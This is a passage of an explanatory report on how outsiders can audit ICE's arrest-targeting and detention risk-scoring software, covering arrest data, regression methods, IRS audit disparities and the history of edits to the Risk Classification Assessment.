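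The Brennan Center's claim reasonably describes the second half of 2025. Kocher's analysis of later records supports it, showing that arrests of people with charges or convictions declined slightly after October while arrests of people with neither rose sharply. But the center also wrote, below its headline, that the administration "has increased arrests only of immigrants with no criminal conviction", which is wrong if the comparison is with the Biden administration.

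The right baseline depends on the claim. To test whether ICE arrests more violent offenders than it did under Biden, an auditor should start in 2024. To test whether the extra money Congress approved in 2025 led to more such arrests, it makes sense to start in the middle of that year. In either case, averaging several weeks is safer than picking one, since a single large operation can change a week's total.

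### The Chicago list

A court case in Chicago produced a smaller but more detailed record. In November 2025, the Justice Department gave a federal judge a list of 614 people whom immigration officers had arrested in the area that year. The Chicago Tribune reported that the government had rated 16 of them, or 2.6%, as a high risk to public safety.

The rating isn't the same as a criminal record, since someone with an old theft conviction might still get a low rating. The 16 therefore isn't directly comparable with the national share of people who have convictions.

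The list wasn't a random sample, either. It came from a dispute over a 2022 settlement that limited warrantless arrests, and covered people whose arrests might have violated it. Since officers are supposed to have warrants for their planned targets, the list probably leaves out most of the people ICE had set out to find. It is better evidence about the people officers came across than about the people they were looking for.

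Even so, the low number is hard to dismiss as the work of ICE's critics. The government produced the ratings while opposing the release of people on the list, so it had a reason to flag anyone it considered dangerous. An audit of the whole Chicago operation still needs the same rating for everyone arrested there, including people officers had warrants for.

### Separating the software from everything else

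Arrest records can show whether the agency's arrests as a whole match its stated priority. They can't separate the software's effect from the effects of orders, arrest goals or officers' choices, because the released data don't show which arrests began with an ELITE lead.

Comparing arrests before and after ELITE wouldn't solve this. According to DHS, the tool became operational in June 2025, weeks after the White House reportedly demanded 3,000 arrests a day and in the same month that large operations began in Los Angeles. Any change in that summer's arrests could be due to all three.

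Blair and Hausman found that the share of people without convictions rose among custodial arrests too, though less than among street arrests. ICE doesn't need an address score to find someone in a jail, so ELITE probably didn't cause that part of the change. A better explanation is that ICE decided to take more people it would once have declined, although local police may also have been arresting different people.

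Arrests also fell in February 2026, after immigration officers killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis and the administration wound down its operation there. Street arrests nationwide returned to roughly their September 2025 level, though there was no sign that ICE had withdrawn its software. Leaders' decisions can evidently change the number of arrests greatly even when the tools stay the same.

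Knowing when each field office got ELITE would allow a much stronger test. Suppose half the offices got it in June and the other half in December. Between spring and autumn, the share of violent offenders among street arrests falls from 12% to 7% in the early offices and from 12% to 9% in the late ones. Orders from headquarters, which reached both groups, could explain the three-point fall common to both. The extra two-point fall in the early offices would be an estimate of ELITE's effect, using a method economists call difference-in-differences.

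The estimate is only valid if the two groups would have followed the same path without ELITE. An auditor could check whether they moved together in the months before June, and whether the late offices lost about two points after December. There are still several ways it could go wrong:

- ICE may have given the tool first to the offices under the most pressure to raise arrests.
- Headquarters may have sent officers from early offices to help late ones, bringing the app with them.
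- An office may have had the tool for months before anyone used it much.
- Large operations move from place to place. In Washington, D.C., ICE arrested 1,200 people without criminal records in 2025 and only 72 in 2026 up to early August, while the number in Maine rose from 125 to about 330, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Part of the data for this test is already public. Kocher notes that the released arrest records now identify the ICE office for each arrest, with 632 sites across 26 regions and no gaps. The test also needs the date each site got ELITE and the number of officers who opened it each week, which are not public. Neither would reveal whom ICE is looking for, so ICE would have a weak case for keeping old dates and totals secret.

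ICE's data doesn't label arrests made before August 2025 as targeted or collateral, so an auditor can't tell how ELITE changed the choice of targets in offices that got it in June. For those offices, the comparison would have to include everyone officers arrested on the street, even people they had never looked up.

Rollout dates could show that ELITE changed who was arrested, but not which part of it was responsible. If arrests shifted toward people with recent addresses, the cause could be the score itself, the default sort order or a supervisor who told officers to start at the top of the list. To tell these apart, an auditor would need a case where only one of them changed, such as a new scoring rule that took effect while the arrest goal and the filters stayed the same.

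## Working out a hidden priority from who gets chosen

An auditor who can't see an agency's scoring rules can still estimate what it favors by comparing the people it chose with the people it passed over. Selection ratios make this comparison one attribute at a time, so they can't show which attribute mattered when attributes are correlated, for instance if people with violent convictions also tend to move often. In that case, the auditor has to estimate the weight of each attribute while holding the others fixed.

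### A model with two weights

Suppose an office pursues a person when this total passes a threshold:

(weight on severity × severity) + (weight on ease × ease) + everything else

Severity is 1 for someone with a violent conviction and 0 for anyone else. Ease is 1 if the office has a recent address for the person and 0 if it has only an old one. "Everything else" covers what the auditor can't see, such as a tip or an officer's hunch.

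Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the two weights from a list of people marked "pursued" or "not pursued". It works with odds, meaning the number of people pursued divided by the number not pursued. Here is an invented office with 2,350 people on its list, of whom it pursued 200:

| Group | Pursued | Not pursued | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent conviction, old address | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
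| Violent conviction, old address | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| No violent conviction, recent address | 160 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| Violent conviction, recent address | 16 | 50 | 0.32 |

A violent conviction doubles the odds of being pursued, whether the person's address is recent or old. A recent address multiplies the odds by eight. The regression coefficients are the natural logarithms of these multipliers, 0.69 for severity and 2.08 for ease, so ease has three times the weight of severity. Someone with no violent conviction and a recent address had a 14% chance of being pursued, while someone with a violent conviction and an old address had a 4% chance.

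The selection ratio alone would make this office look better. People with violent convictions were 10% of those it pursued and 7.2% of its list, a ratio of 1.4. The office could truthfully say that it favored violent offenders, but it gave far more preference to people who were easy to find.

Weights are harder to compare when the attributes use different scales. Most readers will find it easier to judge one attribute expressed in units of the other than a pair of coefficients. If ease were an address confidence score from 0 to 100, the regression might give it a weight of 0.03 per point. A violent conviction, with a weight of 0.69, would then be worth 23 points. The agency would be as likely to pursue someone with a violent conviction whose address scored 70 as someone without one whose address scored 93.

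Adding an attribute to the regression can hide the priority an auditor is looking for. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender avoids certain neighborhoods to avoid borrowers of a certain race. An analysis that controlled for neighborhood would find no discrimination, because the lender uses neighborhood to discriminate. The same could happen with ICE in Oregon, where Judge Kasubhai found that officers had targeted towns because they believed farmworkers lived there. A regression that included the town would attribute the choices to geography. An auditor should run the regression with and without the town and report both results.

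### The data it takes

The auditor also needs data on the people the office did not choose. Of the 200 people pursued, 88% had recent addresses, but that could happen even if the office didn't care about addresses. Suppose the people it passed over had numbered 100, 20, 800 and 80 in the four groups, instead of 1,000, 100, 1,000 and 50. The odds of being pursued would then be 0.2 in every group, and both weights would be zero. The same 200 people are therefore consistent with either a strong preference for easy cases or no preference, and more data on the people pursued would not settle which is right.

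A random sample of the people passed over is enough. If ICE released one in ten of them, the odds of being chosen would be ten times higher in every row, but a violent conviction would still double those odds and a recent address would still multiply them by eight. Only the estimated threshold would change. The invented office would have to release 215 anonymous rows instead of 2,150, which makes the request harder to refuse as too burdensome. The sample has to be random because if it contained too many people with old addresses, ease would seem more important than it was.

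The auditor should again use only what officers knew about each person on the day of the arrest, because counting convictions that ICE discovered afterward would inflate the estimated weight on severity.

Finally, "chosen" has to mean that officers went looking for the person, not that they made an arrest. Suppose an office looks for one in ten of the people on its list, with no preference for anyone, and finds 90% of the people it looks for who have settled lives and 20% of those who move around. It will arrest 9% of the first group and 2% of the second. A regression on arrests would suggest that the office strongly prefers people who are easy to find, even though it has no such preference.

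The arrest records ICE has released don't include failed visits or the people it passed over. Hausman has sued for encounter records, which might fill part of this gap for jails if they include people whom ICE identified there but didn't take into custody.

### Favoring a group, or expecting more from it

A large weight shows what an office selects for, but not why. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a way to tell whether an antipoverty program puts some people first because it places a higher value on them or because they benefit more.

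They model the value of helping a household as

weight on that type of household × (value of each outcome × the program's effect on that outcome, added up, + a fixed value for helping at all)

First they estimate how much each household gains. Then they look for the weights that best explain how the policy ranked the households, using a version of logistic regression designed for rankings.

Their test case is PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and gave poor households an average of 197 pesos a month. In 1998 the government introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages out of 506. The other 186 waited until 2000, so researchers could measure the program's effects by comparing the two groups. Björkegren and colleagues used the poverty scores of 7,767 households and the program's effects on consumption, children's sick days and missed school days.

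The ranking placed indigenous households about 60% higher than otherwise similar ones, but those households also gained much more from the money. After accounting for that, the researchers found that the policy gave indigenous households about 17% less weight than other households. It gave extra weight to households that were poorer, larger or headed by someone with less education.

The 17% figure depends on how the researchers set up the analysis. The weight on indigenous households became slightly positive when they measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or when they used only whether a household was eligible instead of its exact rank. The broader finding, that the ranking alone greatly exaggerated how much the policy favored indigenous households, held up.

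The method can also track a change in policy. Mexico revised the poverty score in 2003, and the weight on indigenous households rose to about 6% above the weight on other households. When the researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about whom such a program should prioritize, the median answer was close to this weight.

VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), an article by the researchers, calls this a "value audit" and suggests that civil society groups could run one without the policymaker's permission. Groups auditing ICE would lack most of what they need. Nobody has randomly assigned arrests to measure how much each kind improves public safety, and outsiders don't have ICE's ranking. The method also needs attributes that affect how much people benefit but that the policy doesn't value. For PROGRESA, the researchers used details of household makeup,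 such as the number of women aged 20 to 34.

Björkegren and colleagues also point out that the comparison needs adjusting if some people cost more to help than others, and this part of their reasoning still applies directly. In the earlier example of a team's week, a serious case took as long as ten easy ones, so a team that chose the serious case was acting as if that arrest were worth at least ten easy ones. The severity weight of 0.69 in the invented office could therefore understate how much the office cares about violent offenders, and ICE could fairly raise this in its defense. To answer that objection, the auditor would need to know how many hours each kind of case takes.

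### Hit rates and borderline cases

Auditors who have no list of the people who weren't chosen often compare hit rates. A hit rate is the share of decisions that turn out to be right, such as the share of police searches that find drugs or weapons. If searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), comparing hit rates has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination.

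The test can mislead because it compares averages, while an officer's standard shows only in borderline cases. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give an example in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband, some Black drivers have a 50% chance, and everyone else has a 1% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The lower rate for Black drivers suggests bias against them, although the officers applied the same standard to everyone.

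The error can even reverse which group appears to face bias. In another of their examples, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The higher search rate and lower find rate for red drivers both suggest bias against them. Officers could produce these numbers by searching red drivers whose chance of guilt is at least 30% and blue drivers whose chance is at least 35%, which would be bias against red drivers. But if it is easier to tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones, the same numbers could come from officers who keep the 30% threshold for red drivers and use 25% for blue drivers, which would be bias against blue drivers.

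Simoiu and colleagues developed a "threshold test" that estimates how likely officers must be to find contraband before they search a driver. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. On average, officers searched white drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 15%, but the threshold was 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers.

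In Raleigh, the two tests gave opposite results. Officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. The researchers think the threshold test is probably right, partly because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed more often, which raises the average success rate for Black drivers.

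For each racial group in each department, the threshold test has three unknowns but only two observed rates. The unknowns are the standard and two numbers that describe how risk varies among drivers. To fill the gap, the researchers assume that risk follows a certain family of curves and that race and department affect it separately. The 7% figure depends on these assumptions.

When an agency is making more arrests, auditors can get a rougher view of borderline cases by looking at whom it added. In an earlier illustration of Blair and Hausman's results, monthly arrests rose from 100 to 440 and arrests of people with violent convictions rose from 10 to 14. Only four of the 340 extra arrests, or about 1%, involved a violent conviction, compared with 3% of all arrests in the later month. The 1% is a better guide to what ICE did with its extra capacity, but it's only a guide because ICE may also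 have changed how it chose the first 100.

### The tax audits

The clearest evidence that a system's objective determines whom it selects comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighborhood. They estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other to overstate it, and checked the estimates against North Carolina voter records that list race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

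Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low or moderate incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. It chose most of these returns using automated software that had no information about race.

To find out why, the researchers needed data on people the software had passed over. The IRS had this data because it audits a small random sample of returns every year, almost line by line. The researchers used nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 to see what the IRS would have found if it had audited different people.

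They then ranked the EITC returns in the random sample in several ways and "audited" the top 1.45%, the same share as the IRS did in reality:

| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted total underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
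| Highest actual total underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reversed when the model selected returns for total underpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits. Both objectives could be described as catching people who pay too little, and neither mentions race. But the largest amounts of underpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and few of them were Black. Overclaimed credits often came from listing a child who didn't meet the rules, an error more common on Black taxpayers' returns.

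Aiming at total underpaid tax would also have found more money, an average of $10,164 per audited return instead of $5,952. But those audits cost the IRS more, about $370 for an EITC return with substantial business income compared with $23 for other EITC returns. For the same number of audits, the new objective would have raised costs almost tenfold, although the extra tax found would have far exceeded the extra cost. An agency that measured itself by audits completed would have had good reason to keep the old objective.

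The choice of objective doesn't explain the whole gap, because a perfect ranking by overclaimed credits would have produced a smaller gap than the real one. The researchers suspect that prediction errors explain some of the rest. For example, birth records more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers, which made it harder to confirm that a claim was valid.

The study is also a good model for identifying a hidden objective. Three kinds of evidence suggested that the IRS was aiming at credit overclaims:

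- Public government documents described this as the purpose of the main program for selecting EITC returns.
- The researchers' model of credit overclaims produced almost the same racial gap as the IRS's real choices.
- The returns that the IRS audited tended to have high predicted overclaims, but their link with predicted total underpaid tax was much weaker.

Outsiders couldn't have done this alone. The team included IRS and Treasury staff, and the IRS shared confidential details of its selection process with some members. No equivalent of the random audits is known for immigration arrests.

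### What the IRS did next

Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, told Congress that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings. He promised far fewer mail audits focused on the EITC and similar credits. He said the IRS had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and that it would test two new ways of choosing EITC returns to audit and publish the results.

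The agency also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from some categories of returns, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). It had used these quotas even though people who file early in the season differ from those who file late. It now picks the most productive cases as they come in.

Another problem was how the IRS counted its successes. When someone doesn't answer a mailed audit, the IRS usually disallows the credit, and the case counts as a success even if the person was entitled to the money. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. In April 2024 GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate the share of audits that lead to no change after excluding these default cases, and the IRS agreed.

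Progress since then is hard to judge. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) confirmed in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that EITC audits had fallen sharply and that the IRS had been using a new scoring model since 2024. One pilot, begun in August 2024, tested the study's idea of focusing on business income, but in May 2025 the IRS had no results yet. It also hadn't set measurable goals for reducing the gap, though it agreed to check the demographics of audited taxpayers every year.

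The unit responsible for estimating taxpayers' race has since lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part-time, according to a GAO finding reported by FedScoop. The IRS rehired some of those it had let go, but the losses could still make the annual checks harder to carry out.

### When several priorities fit the same choices

Even when an auditor has complete data, different priorities may explain an agency's choices equally well. Björkegren and colleagues show that a program that puts poor households first could result from valuing the poor more, from valuing everyone equally if the poor benefit more, or from valuing the rich more if the poor benefit much more.

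If everyone with a recent address in the invented office's records had also entered the country after 2020, and nobody else had, the weight of 2.08 could reflect the address, the date of entry, or any mix of the two. The office might be seeking quick arrests, or it might be pursuing recent arrivals, whom the 2021 Mayorkas memo made an official priority. More records with the same overlap wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

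The auditor would have to find people who fit only one of the two explanations, such as recent arrivals with old addresses. Among people without violent convictions, the office pursued 2% of those with old addresses and 14% of those with recent ones. A rate of about 2% for recent arrivals with old addresses would mean the office was selecting for ease, while a rate of about 14% would mean it was selecting for date of entry.

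The scale of the weights is also arbitrary. If an office's two weights, its threshold and the influence of "everything else" all double, the office will choose people in exactly the same way. A severity weight of 0.9 in one office and 0.7 in another therefore doesn't show that the first cares more about violence. It is safer to compare the ratio of each office's severity weight to its ease weight.

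Several kinds of evidence can rule out some of the explanations:

- **A change in orders.** If ICE's officers in Minnesota followed the January 2026 email requiring a "criminal nexus", the weight on a criminal record should have risen there soon afterwards and not in similar offices elsewhere. If a higher arrest goal drives choices, the weight on ease should rise when headquarters raises the goal.
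- **Competing rankings.** As in the tax study, an auditor can rank the whole list by each suspected objective and see which ranking comes closest to the real choices. The most useful cases are people whom one objective puts near the top and another near the bottom.
- **Random reviews.** ICE could have investigators research a few hundred randomly chosen people on its list, whatever their scores, without arresting anyone. This would show how many dangerous people the usual process misses, as the random tax audits did for underpaid tax.
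- **Internal documents.** A default sort order, a manager's performance review or a training slide can support one explanation over another that fits the numbers equally well.

None of this reveals what anyone intended. Björkegren and colleagues warn that the values implied by a policy can differ from those of the people who made it if those people misjudged its effects. An ICE manager might sincerely believe that sorting by address score is the fastest way to reach violent offenders. If the regression shows that the office mostly reaches people who are easy to find, the manager's belief was wrong, and changing the sort order might fix the problem. If the manager keeps the old order after seeing the result, it becomes much harder to believe that violent offenders are the top priority.

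## What audits of ICE's detention risk score found

The best-documented audit of an ICE algorithm concerns the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), software that advises officers whether to detain or release someone after an arrest. The RCA doesn't choose whom to arrest, but it is useful for judging tools that do, because researchers have obtained its scoring rules, a history of the edits to them, and records of both its recommendations and the officers' decisions. Nobody outside the government has equivalent information about ELITE.

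ICE began testing the RCA in its Baltimore and Washington offices in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. Officials hoped it would limit detention to people who might flee or endanger others. Evans and Koulish published its scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) after a FOIA lawsuit. DHS first told them it had no such records, but under a settlement it released the points for each factor, memos about changes, training material and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. The researchers also asked for evidence supporting the choice of factors and their weights, but received none.

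### From points to a recommendation

The RCA is a set of ordinary rules, so anyone who has them can work out a score by hand. An officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or a serious illness, and the software checks whether the law makes detention mandatory. It then calculates two totals:

- The public safety total adds points for criminal charges and convictions, with more for serious or recent ones. Suspected gang membership, open warrants for violent crimes and past escapes also add points.
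- The flight risk total adds points for signs that someone might disappear, such as having no stable address, and subtracts points for ties to the community.

Each total is rated low, medium or high. In the original version, the two ratings together produced one of four results: release, detain but allow bond (a payment that lets the person leave), detain without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. A supervisor makes the final decision in every case and must explain in writing any override of a recommendation.

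A hypothetical man comes to ICE's attention when police charge him with driving without a license. His only conviction is for the same offense, two years ago. He has lived in the same apartment for four years with his wife and his daughter, who is a US citizen, and he has a lawyer. He has no removal order, no special vulnerability and nothing on his record that makes detention mandatory.

In the first version, the new charge and the old conviction are worth two points each. His public safety total is 4, the top of the low range. For flight risk he gets −1 for living with his family, −1 for the stable address, −2 for his daughter's citizenship and −1 for the lawyer. That makes −5, just enough for a low rating, and the software recommends release.

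ICE then changed the rules twice:

| Version | Public safety | Flight risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2013 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| From January 2014 | 4 (medium) | −10 (low) | Supervisor decides |
| From February 2015 | 0 (low) | −3 (low) | Release |

In January 2014, ICE lowered the highest public safety score that counted as low risk from 4 to 3, so the man became a medium risk even though his score hadn't changed. It also gave more credit for family and a stable address, which didn't help him because his flight risk was already low. In February 2015, it stopped counting most traffic offenses.

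Evans and Koulish also found a legal mistake because they had the rules. ICE had programmed the software to treat a removal charge for violating a protection order as a reason for mandatory detention, although Congress hadn't made detention mandatory for that charge. They think the error may have affected thousands of people. Outcome data alone would have shown only that ICE detained these people, and an auditor could easily have assumed that the law required it.

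### Edits that followed the overrides

In February 2013, supervisors overrode 25% of the software's recommendations. The most common reason was that the software suggested bond for people in expedited removal, a fast deportation process without a hearing before a judge, and supervisors wanted them detained without bond. The second most common reason was drunk or drugged driving. In about 30% of cases with such a charge or conviction, supervisors changed "detain, eligible for bond" to detention without bond. Some field offices had a policy of never offering these people bond.

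ICE changed the risk score instead of telling those offices to follow it. Supervisors were detaining people with minor records, so ICE raised those people's risk ratings. Headquarters wrote in a January 2014 memo that the edits would bring the software closer to ICE's priorities and to the "actual Detain/Release decisions" of its staff. It expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the recommendations. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the changes on what people did after release.

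Some of the 2014 edits made the tool more lenient. ICE reduced the points for petty theft and illegal re-entry, and the software began recommending release for people with a low public safety rating and a medium flight risk. Supervisors had apparently been overriding some recommendations for being too strict.

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied the 1.4 million assessments, which cover 19 versions of the software between 2012 and 2016. They also concluded that ICE edited the rules to reduce disagreement, and found that officers objected more often to low risk ratings than to high ones. But the edits don't explain every change in the rate of disagreement. It fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, and rose from about 4% to almost 14% before the 2016 election, each time while officers were using a single version.

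The February 2015 edit came from new enforcement priorities that President Obama had announced in November 2014. One priority group was people who had entered unlawfully after January 1, 2014. ICE gave these people 14 flight risk points, and nine were enough for a high rating. If the man in the example had entered in March 2014 and ICE had arrested him in 2015, his total would have been 11 instead of −3, and the software would have left his case to a supervisor. The edit also removed bond from the possible recommendations.

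In this case, the change history shows that ICE did build a declared priority into its software. Evans and Koulish object that the priority didn't belong there, because the RCA was supposed to measure risk. Having arrived recently may be a reason to prioritize someone for deportation, but it doesn't show that the person will flee.

Auditors found a similar problem with drunk driving. A drunk driving charge added seven points to the total ICE used to decide whether to detain someone, as many as intentional homicide. But when ICE used the public safety total to decide how much security a detainee needed, it removed those extra points and scored the offense as low or moderate. If drunk drivers were as dangerous as the first total implied, ICE should have wanted them under tighter security too. Comparing how an agency scores the same fact for two purposes is an easy test that could reveal hidden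 priorities in other systems.

### Removing "release"

On June 5, 2017, ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release for anyone. DHS later said, in a statement quoted by Defense One (2018), that the purpose was to align ICE's processes with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement. ICE also cut by two thirds the share of cases that the software referred to a supervisor. From then on, the software recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

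Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured how the edit affected people's chances of release. Hausman used regression discontinuity in time, which estimates the trend in releases up to the day of the edit and the trend after it, then measures the gap between the two on that day. Simply comparing 2016 with 2018 wouldn't have isolated the edit's effect, because a new president had also changed officers' instructions and the kinds of people they arrested.

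The method works because most other influences change gradually. The people ICE processed on June 2 were probably much like those it processed on June 9, and largely the same officers handled both groups. Trump had signed the executive order in January, so the order alone can't explain a sudden drop in June. The estimate would be wrong if something else took effect on the same day, such as a memo telling officers to stop releasing people.

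Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The software was now recommending detention far more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to reject that recommendation. Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the software's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting where officials so rarely reject a recommendation to detain. In one criminal bail study he cites, judges overrode more than half of the detention recommendations. Unlike judges, who are independent, ICE officers answer to the supervisors who review their decisions.

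Officers were already rejecting most release recommendations, so removing them may have made such a difference because the software also referred fewer cases to supervisors. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the old software recommended release in five, referred 24 to supervisors, and recommended detention in 71. Officers released two of the five, supervisors released eight of the 24, and none of the other 71 people were released, for a total of ten releases. The new software refers only eight cases and recommends detention in the other 92. Supervisors release a third of the eight, or about three, and officers release two of the 92, for a total of five.

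In this invented example, dropping the word "release" leads to two fewer releases. The cut in referrals, a less noticeable edit, leads to about five fewer, though officers restore two through overrides. Hausman couldn't separate the effects of each part of the real change, which also altered the flight risk scores, and he had no demographic data to show whether it affected some groups more than others.

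### Low-risk people in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued for ICE's local records under FOIA. Hausman, who had been a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until 2019, analyzed 20,433 decisions by the New York field office for the group. His sworn summary, *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), includes figures for people whom the software rated low on both public safety and flight risk:

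| Year | People rated low on both | Software recommended release | ICE released or allowed bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 85 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 215 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 30 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 36 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 3 |

Up to June 5, 2017, ICE released, or allowed bond for, 47% of these people (409 of 874). Afterwards it did so for just under 4% (12 of 322). In *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, NYCLU gives the second figure as 3%, which leaves out bond.

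Hausman stated that the change in the software's recommendations "precipitated" the change in decisions, but the yearly figures suggest that it was only part of the cause in New York. All 148 release recommendations in 2017 came before the June edit, yet ICE released or allowed bond for only 36 low-risk people all year. ICE must therefore have detained at least 112 of the 148, or 76%, without bond. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that New York officers began rejecting release recommendations in February 2017, and described the June edit as formalizing a practice officers had already started.

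This is consistent with Hausman's later national study, which measures only the additional drop at the time of the edit. Officers may have become stricter after the inauguration and again when the software changed.

Across all risk levels, the New York office detained 92% of people without bond in 2015, up from 60% in 2014. That increase was much larger than the one in 2017. The edit that removed bond recommendations came in February 2015. But the number of cases also halved that year, after Obama narrowed the priorities, so ICE may have been arresting people with more serious records.

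The definition of "low risk" also changed over time. Someone with two recent traffic offenses could be rated low risk in 2013, medium in 2014 and low again in 2015. According to NYCLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the 2017 edit also moved longstanding residents into the high-risk category. To compare years, an auditor should recalculate everyone's rating under one version of the rules, which requires each person's individual risk factors as well as their final rating.

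### The lawsuit over the New York figures

NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defense group, used these figures in a class action filed in February 2020. They argued that ICE was detaining nearly everyone it arrested in the New York area, although the law required it to consider each person individually. The next month, a federal judge ordered the field office to end this practice and assess people within 48 hours of arrest, according to NYCLU. NYCLU later told the court that ICE was still using the altered software.

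The two sides settled in March 2022. ICE disputed the allegations and said it had never had a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). ICE agreed to consider release in every case the settlement covered, train its officers, document each assessment and report regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

The lawyers learned from those reports that the settlement wasn't working. In March 2025 they told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered nobody bond between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Joe Biden was president for most of that period, so the practice wasn't tied to one administration. Judge Alvin Hellerstein later ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, Newsday reported.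 He ordered the agency to develop a compliance plan with the plaintiffs and extended the monitoring by a day for every day it failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

The data was enough to win an injunction, a settlement and an enforcement order, but as of early 2025 it hadn't changed the outcome for the people ICE arrested. Because an officer can complete an individual assessment for every person and still detain all of them, the lawyers needed continuing figures on outcomes as well as proof that officers were completing the forms.

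### The Hurricane Score

ICE built another risk score, the Hurricane Score, for people it had released under supervision. It estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely someone was to abscond (stop reporting to ICE and disappear). Officers used it when they reviewed how closely to supervise a person and what monitoring technology to assign. Like the RCA, it was not used to choose whom to arrest.

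Unlike the RCA, the Hurricane Score was a machine learning model. ICE trained it on the closed cases of people who had been in the same supervision program, according to DHS's *Hurricane Score* (2025), an entry in the department's AI inventory. The model had been in use since February 2019, and its inputs included age and sex.

Training on closed cases can distort the estimates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people abscond and ICE closes their cases within a year. Of the 900 who keep reporting, only 300 have their cases closed in that time. The training data would then include only those 400 closed cases, and the rate of absconding would appear to be 25% instead of 10%. The scores could still rank people correctly, but an officer who took a 5 to mean that someone would probably disappear could be badly wrong.

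DHS classed the score as high-impact and reported doing the required testing, impact assessment and monitoring, with a review by its chief AI officer. It published no accuracy figures in the entry. It acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to stricter requirements, and said officers reduced that risk by treating the score as one of many factors. People could not appeal. DHS said that law, operational limits or government-wide guidance prevented appeals, but did not specify which.

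ICE had retired the score by July 2026, when DHS revised its inventory. FedScoop quotes a guess by Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, that the score hadn't helped ICE as the agency intended. DHS didn't comment. ICE could settle the question by releasing the number of people with each score who later absconded. Because the score is no longer used, this would reveal nothing about current operations. ICE should also say what officers use instead, which may be another score or, once again, their own judgment.

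### Do officers make the final decision?

In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke responded to criticism of the RCA by saying, "Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers." He also said that the software could still make recommendations about bond, but that is hard to reconcile with records from New York, where it didn't recommend bond in any of the 11,185 cases after February 13, 2015.

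Bourke was right about the procedure, and early data shows that staff overrode a quarter of the software's recommendations in February 2013, sometimes to be more lenient. Of 151 low-risk people in New York that year, the software recommended releasing 56 and detaining 95. ICE released or allowed bond for 85, so at least 29 of the 95 got a better result than the software recommended.

The 2017 edit to the software's recommendations is a stronger test of the claim that officers judged each case independently. If they had, the edit shouldn't have changed their decisions, but releases fell by half. Although officers formally had the final say, whoever edited the software strongly influenced their decisions.

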